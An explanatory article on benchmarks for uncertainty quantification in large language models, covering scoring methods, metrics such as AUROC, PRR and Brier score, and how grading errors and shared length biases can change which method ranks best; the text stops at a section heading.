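# Benchmarks of uncertainty in large language models: their main design problems and how newer ones address them

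## What does a benchmark of language model uncertainty measure?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to tell the two apart by giving each answer a score. An *uncertainty score* is higher, and a *confidence score* lower, when the answer is supposed to be less reliable. Any procedure that produces such scores is an *uncertainty method*. An uncertainty benchmark tests the scores with a set of questions, a rule for deciding which answers are wrong, and a number summarizing how well the scores identify the wrong ones.

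A model's overall accuracy is little help in judging a particular answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. One is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so a user can check those and rely on the rest. The other is equally confident in every answer, so the user must check them all or accept one error in ten without warning. Asking a model how sure it is may not help. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then, when the user asked, said it was "100% confident".

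A system can use a working uncertainty score to decide when to decline to answer, look the matter up, ask the user what they meant, or send the case to a person. *ReDAct* (2026) uses uncertainty in software agents, where a model takes a series of actions. It pairs small models with large ones and uses uncertainty to decide when to defer.

### Four ways to produce a score

The methods that need the least computation use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The product of these probabilities is the *sequence probability*. If a model writes a three-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sequence probability is 0.36, and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 can serve as the uncertainty score. This takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer, but commercial services often withhold the probabilities. The score also depends on length. No token's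 probability exceeds 1, so extra tokens tend to lower the product, and a wordy correct answer can get a higher uncertainty score than a terse one. A common fix is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.71 in this example. This assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes roughly true.

A second family of methods asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers agree. Because a model can word the same answer in many ways, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced *semantic entropy*, which compares meanings instead of strings. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. In their worked example, the question is the capital of France, and the model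 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. The first two mean the same, so the method merges them into a group with probability 0.9, and the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33. A smaller language model decides whether to merge two answers by checking whether each, read together with the question, logically implies the other. The method requires a handful of extra generations per question, and it misses errors that the model repeats every time, since answers that all agree get a low score.

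*Verbalised confidence* is the confidence that a model states when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows every multiple-choice question with a request for an answer letter and a probability from 0 to 100. This method works with any model that can follow an instruction and needs no access to the model's internals, but small models do it badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" instead of a stated number.

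Finally, trained probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input and predict whether its answer is right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built one by fitting a logistic regression to the model's last hidden state. A probe requires access to the activations and a set of graded answers to train on, and this one did worse on types of question that were absent from its training data. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about accuracy and stated confidence lie along almost perpendicular directions in the activations (cosine similarity below 0.04). A probe can therefore pick up information about accuracy that is missing from the model's stated confidence.

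The boundaries between these families are loose. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) adds a hybrid family for methods that combine token probabilities with agreement. It classifies semantic entropy as hybrid because that method adds up sequence probabilities within each group.

### The standard test on one trivia question

The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is a good example of how researchers test such methods. In one question from TriviaQA, a public dataset of trivia questions with answers, the model has to name the European country whose national music is fado. The model, LLaMA 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, first answers once at a low temperature, which keeps it close to its most probable text. It writes "Portugal," and the researchers grade this answer. The model then answers ten more times at a higher temperature, and these samples are used only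 to compute the semantic entropy. The samples printed in the paper all name Portugal, so they form one group and the uncertainty is low.

The *grader* is the rule or model that marks an answer right or wrong. It then compares "Portugal." with the *reference answer*, the one the dataset lists as correct, and marks it right. The question now has two values, a low uncertainty score and a grade of "right". Farquhar and colleagues repeated this for 400 questions from each of five datasets, with six models, and computed summary metrics over all the pairs of values. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the datasets because, with the passages, the models made too few mistakes to test error detection.

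In the same experiment, the researchers asked about the function of the protein STARD10, and the samples named three unrelated functions. The entropy was high and the answer was wrong, which counts in the method's favour. A third question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", which is right, since the reference answer is 1998. But some samples gave the full date and others only the year, a distinction few users would care about. The method failed here because it put them in separate groups, which made the entropy high.

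These benchmarks test whether a score predicts mistakes, which is slightly different from measuring uncertainty. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of true uncertainty labels as a basic difficulty of the field. We can look up whether fado is Portuguese, but we have no record of how uncertain the model was, or should have been, when it answered, so benchmarks use correctness instead. If a model guesses and happens to be right, a method that correctly reports high uncertainty is penalized. If a model has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it every time, a method that measures agreement will report low uncertainty. That accurately describes the model's behaviour, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of lucky guesses, because a model that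 is guessing will be wrong more often, but it does not reduce the effect of misconceptions in the same way.

### Turning scores and grades into one figure

The most common metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, suppose two right answers have scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.3 and 0.8. The right answer has the lower score in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.3, so AUROC is 0.75. An uncertainty score with no information gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would not change it.

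In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 on this scale over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The averages were 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.687 for the trained probe. So when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, even the best of these methods rated the wrong one as more certain about one time in five.

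AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. Where the grader returns a degree of quality, as for a translation, someone has to choose a threshold, and Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, object that researchers have chosen theirs rather arbitrarily. They prefer the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which needs no threshold. The idea is to drop answers one at a time, most uncertain first, and watch the average quality of the remaining ones. Plotted against the share of answers dropped, this gives a rejection curve. PRR compares the area under that curve with the areas for random dropping and for an oracle that always drops the worst answer first:

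PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

The same four answers give these curves:

| Answers dropped | Accuracy of the rest, by uncertainty score | By the oracle | At random (on average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The score matches the oracle at first because the most uncertain answer (0.8) is wrong. Then it drops a right answer (0.4) while keeping a wrong one (0.3). If we use the sum of each column as the area, PRR is (2.67 − 2) / (3.17 − 2), or about 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than dropping answers at random, 1 means it does as well as the oracle, and a negative value means it does worse than random.

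Researchers must choose how much of the curve to include when computing PRR. Goloburda and colleagues stop at 75% of answers dropped, reasoning that no real system would reject everything. *ReDAct* stops at 50% to keep heavy rejection from inflating the quality figures. In the toy case, leaving out the last row of the table cuts PRR from 0.57 to 0.25, even though the answers and scores are the same. The effect is exaggerated because there are only four answers, but a PRR is hard to interpret unless the cut-off is reported.

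AUROC and PRR both test ranking, while *calibration* concerns the confidence values themselves. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Neither property implies the other. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC is 0.5). Conversely, a model that reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly but is miscalibrated, because all its answers with 95% confidence are wrong. The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into bins by confidence. Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and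 von der Wense examined nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but none on calibration.

### Comparing methods and comparing models

People use these benchmarks for two purposes that are easy to run together. One is to find the best uncertainty method for a given model. The model, its answers and the grades then stay the same, and only the scores change, so a difference in AUROC or PRR comes from the methods. Vashurin and colleagues ran more than two dozen methods through one software framework in this way. Plain sequence probability turned out to be hard to beat on question answering with short outputs, while on summarisation most methods based on token probabilities did about as badly as random dropping, or worse. (Verbalised confidence fits this design less neatly, because asking for a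 confidence changes the prompt and may change the answer too.)

The other purpose is to compare models. The method stays fixed while the models vary, so the answers and the number of mistakes vary too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models the same 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and compared their stated confidences by Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

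The paper also stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated, which it says was Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is small, since both models have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals. The one human volunteer is a clearer example, with an accuracy of 70.5%, twelve points below Gemini, and a Brier score of 0.105. Someone who is wrong more often can score nearly as well by judging better which answers are likely to be wrong. Because a Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, ranking models by it only partly ranks how well they estimate their own chances of being right.

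### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty lies in the question or the world, and more knowledge of the same input would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. Shorinwa and colleagues give an example of each. Uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature is aleatoric, because no amount of training data will let a model predict it with certainty. Uncertainty about the seventh decimal of the square root of 2 is epistemic, because the digit is fixed at 5. GPT-4o mini answered 6, an error that more training could have corrected.

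The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what information the model is given. Tomorrow's temperature is far more uncertain for a model given only the question than for one also given tonight's forecast. Some uncertainty in language fits neither category well. Goloburda and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. The model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and a dozen other answers, and a method that measures agreement between answers will report high uncertainty even though all of them are correct. A vague question also produces scattered answers, but that uncertainty disappears once the user explains what they meant, so calling it irreducible seems wrong.

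The source of a model's uncertainty matters to users because different sources need different responses. A model that lacks knowledge should search or decline to answer, while one given a vague question should ask the user to clarify it. A single uncertainty score can't distinguish these cases, and an ordinary benchmark doesn't test for the difference because it records only whether the answer was right.

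### What a protocol has to specify

A score might predict properties other than correctness. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 159 papers and breaks an evaluation protocol into three choices. The *target* is the property that the score should predict. The *criterion* decides whether a given case has that property; for correctness, the criterion is the grader. The *metric* measures how well the scores track those decisions. The survey distinguishes four targets. Some papers use more than one, so the counts per target add up to more than 159.

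| Target | What the score should predict | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Whether the answer matches the reference answer | 146 |
| Grounding | Whether the answer rests on the text that the model was given | 11 |
| Underspecification | Whether the question is unanswerable, ambiguous or unlike familiar inputs | 3 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the answer reflects the model's own knowledge or reasoning | 6 |

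The same output can be labeled differently depending on the target. For example, a summary may follow its source document closely and repeat the document's error, making it grounded but incorrect. Underspecification depends only on the question, so the label exists before any model answers. Unlike the other targets, faithfulness needs no reference answer. Researchers compare two signals from the same model, such as its stated confidence and the agreement among its samples.

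The criterion can vary as much as the target. Some graders measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Others use a second language model, a *model judge*, to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Papers call both measures "correctness" and often don't say which one they used. Liang and colleagues count seven families of metrics, of which ranking is by far the most common. Of the 146 papers that target correctness, 81 report only ranking metrics, so their readers can't tell whether, for example, answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

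The fado test's target was correctness, its criterion was an automatic comparison with the dataset's answer, and one of its metrics was AUROC. Changing any of these three can change which method looks best.

Uncertainty benchmarks usually test whether a model's uncertainty score predicts whether its answer will be graded correct, and most of their design problems come from this setup. Graders make mistakes, and when those mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as answer length, the benchmark can favour the wrong method. Many questions have several right answers, or none until the user clarifies, and a single reference answer cannot capture that. A grade of right or wrong also doesn't show how uncertain the model should have been. The usual datasets consist of short factual questions, so results may not carry over to other subjects, or to long answers that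 mix true and false claims. A method can have a high AUROC even when its confidence values are too inaccurate to act on. Because prompts, models, graders and cut-offs vary between papers, two published figures for the same method may not be comparable.

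## How do grading errors change which uncertainty method looks best?

In the fado test, the model's answer, "Portugal.", matched the reference answer, so almost any grader would have marked it right. Several common graders would have marked "The European country whose national music is fado is Portugal." wrong, although it is just as good an answer. Such mistakes make the model look less accurate than it is. In an uncertainty benchmark, they can also change which method scores best, because a method gets credit for assigning high uncertainty to answers that the grader marks wrong, even when those answers are right.

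### How word overlap becomes a verdict

ROUGE is a family of word-overlap measures that researchers first used to assess summaries. The usual variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reference answer gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the model's answer gives precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For the ten-word fado sentence, recall is 1 and precision is 1/10, so F1 is only 0.18.

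To grade answers with F1, researchers choose a threshold and count any answer that reaches it as right. When the reference answer is a single word, the threshold limits how long a correct answer can be, because an answer of *n* words that contains the reference gets an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1). A threshold of 0.5 accepts correct answers of up to 3 words, 0.3 accepts up to 5, and 0.1 accepts up to 19.

Wrong answers can also pass. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output), gives an example about the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*. The answer "23 episodes" shares one of its two words with the reference answer, "24 episodes", so its ROUGE score is 0.5 and it passes at a threshold of 0.3. Conversely, "elevation" scores zero when the reference answer for what a topographic map shows is "relief". But the most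 common ROUGE error in the study was failing correct answers for being too long.

Papers use different thresholds. Santilli and colleagues list 0.5 for ROUGE-L in several papers, including the one by Kuhn and colleagues, and a range from 0.1 to 1.0 in others. Farquhar and colleagues used 0.3 with a related word-overlap measure. The best threshold depends on the dataset and on how wordy the model is. Older question-answering systems learned from each dataset's answers and so wrote in the same terse form, whereas a chat model tends to write sentences. When Santilli and colleagues compared graders with human annotators, agreement changed sharply with the threshold, and with a badly chosen threshold a grader could give almost every answer the same mark.

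*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) points out a problem with a widely used implementation of two other overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. It returns zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in the usual datasets have one or two words, so even a perfect answer can get zero.

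These graders are still in use. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026 and drawn from the main computational linguistics archive. Model judges were the most common graders (39% of the papers), followed by word overlap (28%) and exact or approximate string matching (21%). Ilia and Aziz could not identify the grader in 10% of the papers. Only 14 of the 61 papers with an automatic grader checked it against human judgements.

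### Random errors shrink the differences

Not every grading error favours a particular method. Suppose half of the answers are truly right and the grader flips each label with probability *p*, regardless of the uncertainty score. Call the true AUROC *A*. The measured AUROC comes from pairs that contain one answer marked right and one marked wrong, and there are three kinds of pair:

| Labels in the pair | Probability | Chance that the answer marked right has the lower uncertainty score |
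| --- | --- | --- |
| Both correct | (1 − *p*)² | *A* |
| One correct, one flipped | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 1/2 |
| Both flipped | *p*² | 1 − *A* |

The chance in the middle row is 1/2 because both answers are truly right or both are truly wrong, so neither is more likely to have the lower score. Multiplying across and adding up gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive:

measured AUROC = *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*

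If the grader flips a tenth of the labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The better method still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. The noise from using a limited number of questions doesn't shrink with the gap, so two methods of similar quality are more easily ranked in the wrong order by chance.

Random grading errors move AUROC towards 0.5, as the appendix of Santilli and colleagues shows, so their description of AUROC as "unbiased" under such errors is misleading. On average, though, random errors preserve the order of the methods, provided that the grader is better than chance.

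The appendix also covers the case where right and wrong answers are not equally common. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their expression simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(*a* + *b* − 1)

The same rate of grading errors therefore lowers the measured AUROC much more when the model is accurate. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and the grader again flips a tenth of the labels. Of all the answers, 9% are right but marked wrong (a tenth of the 90%), and another 9% are wrong and marked wrong (nine tenths of the 10%). Half of the answers marked wrong are therefore right. A true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65, and one of 0.70 as 0.60. A strong model can look worse at detecting its own mistakes than a weak one just because it makes fewer of them.

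### Shared bias can reverse the order

The ranking of uncertainty methods is reliable only if the grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, both among answers that are truly right and among those that are truly wrong. Santilli and colleagues show that if the grader tends to fail right answers with high uncertainty scores, or to pass wrong answers with low ones, the measured AUROC comes out too high, and that the opposite pattern makes it too low. The size of this distortion depends on the method, so it can change the ranking, and collecting more questions doesn't fix it.

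In the simplest example, a method uses the number of words in each of eight answers as its uncertainty score. The grader marks every answer over ten words wrong and grades the rest correctly. For comparison, the last column shows the scores of a flawless method, which gives every right answer a lower score than every wrong one.

| Words (= length score) | Truth | Grader's mark | Flawless method's score |
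| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Right | Right | 0.1 |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.6 |
| 5 | Right | Right | 0.4 |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.8 |
| 18 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 |
| 19 | Right | Wrong | 0.2 |
| 23 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| 24 | Right | Wrong | 0.3 |

Under the true labels, answer length predicts correctness no better than chance. A right answer is shorter than a wrong one in 8 of the 16 possible pairs, so length has an AUROC of 0.50. The grader, however, marks only the 2-word and 5-word answers right. They are shorter than the six answers marked wrong in 11 of 12 pairs, all except 5 words against 3, so the measured AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The flawless method correctly gives low uncertainty to two right answers that the grader marked wrong, so its AUROC drops from 1 to 10/12, or about 0.83, and the benchmark ranks it below answer length.

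Ielanskyi and colleagues also derive a formula for systematic errors, but they assume that a comparison between two answers of the same true class is equally likely to go either way. Here, the length score agrees with the grader in all four comparisons between the two short right answers and the two long right answers that the grader failed, when chance would give two on average. The assumption works for random errors, but when the score and the grader share a bias, these comparisons help distort the result.

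A *shared bias* is any property of answers that affects both the uncertainty score and the grader's errors. Length is an obvious candidate because longer answers tend to have both a lower ROUGE F1 and a lower sequence probability. Versions of semantic entropy that use sequence probabilities can also depend on length. Santilli and colleagues suggest other candidates that they did not test. Unusual words may lower both a model's token probabilities and the answer's overlap with the reference. Writing style may affect both verbalised confidence and a model judge's grades. If the same language model produces the uncertainty score and grades the answer, it may make the same mistake in both.

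### How far rankings move in practice

In *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined 14 uncertainty methods with 31 measures of summary quality, from ROUGE-L to GPT-3.5 judging relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency. The ranking of methods depended on the quality measure, even with PRR, which avoids thresholds. In one set of results, all eight methods did worse than random dropping when ROUGE-L measured quality. In another, all eight did better than random dropping when UniEval, a trained evaluation model, measured factual consistency. Even when GPT-3.5 judged only relevance, the ranking could change depending on whether it compared the summary with the source text or with the reference summary.

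Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different qualities, not from grading errors. A fluent summary can be inconsistent with its source, so a method that predicts poor fluency needn't predict inconsistency. But He and colleagues also had human ratings for 100 dialogue summaries, and some methods ranked differently under those ratings than under the automatic measures. Judged by the human ratings, the uncertainty methods often did no better than dropping summaries at random.

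Short factual questions allow a cleaner test because people can usually agree on whether an answer matches the reference answer. Santilli and colleagues ran eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets with four models of about 7 billion parameters, then graded the same answers in seven ways. The ranking of methods, averaged over datasets and models, changed with the grader. Sequence probability, perplexity (one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and trained probes moved the most. The probes' training labels also came from graders, so the probes may have learned to predict the graders' mistakes.

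The clearest sign of shared bias came from two baselines that used only the length of the answer, measured in tokens or characters. Both were competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap graders and the embedding graders, which compare numerical representations of the two texts, but they came last under the model judges.

To compare the graders, Santilli and colleagues collected human labels for 450 answers by one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, with four annotators per answer. The two model judges agreed best with the annotators. One was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a grading prompt, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. The next best was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires the model's answer to contain every word of the reference answer in order. Recall ignores the length of the model's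 answer, but this lets a model pass by listing several guesses if one of them is right. These three graders also gave fairly stable rankings of the uncertainty methods, as expected if their errors are small and mostly unrelated to the uncertainty scores.

The experiment was close to a worst case for ROUGE's F1 because the prompt asked for a complete sentence, while many reference answers are only a few words long. Errors in the reference answers would also go unnoticed in the human labels, because annotators were instructed to compare each answer with the reference answer and ignore their own knowledge.

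### One model, two graders

*The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets, grading the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often gave longer ones. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE and 39.0% under the judge, so ROUGE must have marked wrong at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted.

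These are the AUROC values for Mistral on NQ-Open, without example questions in the prompt:

| Score | Graded by ROUGE | Graded by the model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 0.934 (1st) | 0.634 (5th) |
| eRank | 0.925 (2nd) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 (3rd) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (4th) | 0.584 (6th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (5th) | 0.729 (1st) |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 (6th) | 0.645 (4th) |
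| LogDet | 0.628 (7th) | 0.508 (7th) |

eRank, Eigenscore and LogDet all measure how spread out the model's internal activations are. With ROUGE as the grader, none of the methods beats token count. Switching to the judge moves semantic entropy from fifth place to first and token count down to fifth.

Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of about 31%. The paper gives the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new score instead of the old one. Neither percentage is very informative, because chance is 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's margin over chance fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

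This was also the most extreme case in the paper. The score for Llama's perplexity on the same dataset barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.700, and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which shows the model how short an answer should be, narrowed but did not close the gap for Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open (0.804 against 0.632). So the effect of grading errors depends heavily on how closely a model's style matches the reference answers.

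Answer length explains much of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it. For Mistral, the paper reports correlations with answer length of 0.89 for Eigenscore and 0.80 for eRank, two methods that look far better under ROUGE. But the correlation for perplexity is −0.42, so a grader that fails long answers should make perplexity look worse. Perplexity also looks better under ROUGE, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some other property of the answers may contribute, or the two analyses may use different sign conventions.

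Length can easily distort the result. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers adds no information and doesn't make any answer less true, but on NQ-Open it raised the AUROC under ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

The evidence for trusting the judge over ROUGE comes from 200 of Mistral's answers, each checked by three people. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed. It can therefore show which grader is usually right when they disagree, but it overstates how often they disagree, and the kappa scores don't estimate how often either grader errs in general.

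The judge also counted refusals as hallucinations, which affects what the AUROC means. "I don't know" isn't a false statement, but a method that is good at recognizing refusals would get credit here for detecting hallucinations. This matters little for Mistral, which refused 72 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when given no examples. It matters more for Llama, which refused 692 of them when given five.

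### Length is also a real signal

Length is still related to correctness. Even with the judge's labels, length alone gets an AUROC of 0.634 for Mistral in the table above. When the prompt includes examples, it reaches 0.729 on TriviaQA, not far behind semantic entropy at 0.765. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that wrong answers tend to be longer, possibly because the model elaborates on an early mistake. A benchmark should give credit for a real relationship between length and wrong answers, but not for one between length and the grader's errors, and AUROC doesn't distinguish between them.

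Comparing only answers of similar length helps show how much a method depends on length. *UMAS* (2026), which proposes an uncertainty method for systems of several cooperating models, sorts the questions in each of its 20 test settings into four bins by length and computes AUROC within each bin. The AUROC of length alone falls from 0.663 to 0.560. The proposed method falls from 0.745 to 0.693 and its lead over the best competitor narrows from 0.120 to 0.082, but the ranking of methods stays the same. *U-Space* (2026) reports a similar fall for the length of a model's written reasoning, from 0.686 to 0.524. Before the correction, length nearly matched a supervised method, which scored 0.688.

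This control removes the real signal in length along with the false one, so it may be too strict on a method that uses length sensibly. It is still useful for testing whether a method provides information beyond word count. It also handles only one shared bias, so a grader that misjudges rare words or a particular style would still distort comparisons between answers of equal length.

Graders that require an exact match to a number or option letter avoid the length problem, with one exception. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) notes that the bias returns if the grader marks every response it can't parse as wrong and long responses are harder to parse.

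### Picking a favourable grader

If the ranking depends on the grader, a researcher can improve a method's apparent performance by choosing the grader after seeing the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much difference this can make. For a baseline, they averaged the results over several model judges and counted how often each uncertainty method ranked in the top three across combinations of model and dataset. Then, for each method, they searched for the grader and settings that helped it most.

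| Method | Share of cases in the top three, reference graders | Share with the most favourable grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token probability, which scores an answer by its least likely token, gained the most. It rose into the top three in half of the cases, although neither the method nor the answers had changed. TokenSAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning, gained nothing. Someone free to choose the grader could even make plain sequence probability appear to beat length-normalised semantic entropy, which was well ahead of it on the reference.

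The experiment shows what is possible but doesn't show whether researchers have done it. Some of the gain would appear even if graders differed only by random noise, since the best of many noisy results is usually better than the average. But when a paper reports a single grader, readers can't tell whether the choice was arbitrary, conventional or convenient, because any of these could produce the same table.

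### Model judges are better, but their errors still matter

The 2025 studies gave reason to replace ROUGE with a model judge. Ilia and Aziz tested whether a grader's agreement with humans is enough to make it reliable for comparing uncertainty methods. They collected answers from four small Llama and Qwen models to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of which are ambiguous. One person marked every answer, and a second person also marked the answers for two of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Ilia and Aziz then compared seven uncertainty methods using the human labels and a range of automatic graders.

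The researchers sorted the graders into good, medium and bad by how well their marks agreed with the human labels, measured by F1, with cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the good graders included two model judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama-3.1-8B itself, as well as ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1. Raising that threshold to 0.3 made ROUGE-L a medium grader. Exact string matching was a bad grader because it rejects almost any free-text answer that isn't worded like the reference answer.

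The methods that were best under the human labels usually lost the most. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, verbalised confidence ranked first with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 with good graders and 0.22 with medium graders, which put it between fourth and fifth place. By contrast, ordinary entropy ranked last of the seven methods for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.67. With bad graders, its AUROC rose by 0.29 and it usually ranked first.

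The formula for random errors already predicts part of the greater harm to good methods, which Ilia and Aziz present as a new finding. Random errors shrink the distance between AUROC and 0.5 by a fixed proportion, so a method at 0.92 loses more than one at 0.69. Selection also contributes, because with only about 100 answers per combination, the top-ranked method has probably been a little lucky, and some of that luck disappears under different labels. Random errors can't explain why a last-placed method would rise to the top with an AUROC far above its true value, which requires errors that correlate with the scores.

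The results suggest that these errors favour sequence probability. In three of the twelve combinations, the best method under human labels was sequence probability or its length-normalised version, and bad graders made it look even better in all three. In the other nine, the best method was verbalised confidence, P(True) or a measure of agreement between samples, and bad graders made it look worse in eight. This would fit a bias shared by token probabilities and graders that depend on wording. Length alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the best method was already normalised for length in two of the first three combinations. Twelve combinations with overlapping questions and models are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, it casts doubt on older benchmarks in which sequence probability did well under ROUGE.

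A grader's overall agreement with humans was at best a rough guide to whether it would rank uncertainty methods as human grading does. Even among graders with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. F1 depends on how many answers are misgraded, but not on the uncertainty scores those answers received. When a grader marks a correct answer wrong, methods that gave the answer low uncertainty lose credit and those that gave it high uncertainty gain some. Two graders that make the same number of mistakes can therefore produce different rankings.

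Ilia and Aziz plotted the uncertainty scores of the answers that each grader got wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the mistakes of ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 seemed to hurt verbalised confidence most, while GPT-5.4 mini's mistakes seemed to hurt sequence probability most. The comparison is tentative because good graders make few mistakes on 100 answers, so the plots contain few points. Still, it suggests that switching to a model judge can replace one shared bias with another. Detecting this requires human labels for some of the benchmark's own answers, which most of the papers in their survey lacked.

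## How can answers be labelled more reliably?

If a benchmark of short factual answers still grades by word overlap, switching to a model judge probably removes more grading error than any other single change. Using several judges makes the result depend less on the choice of judge. Exact graders need no judge, but they work only for some tasks. None of these methods helps when the reference answer is wrong.

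### Why model judges agree better with people

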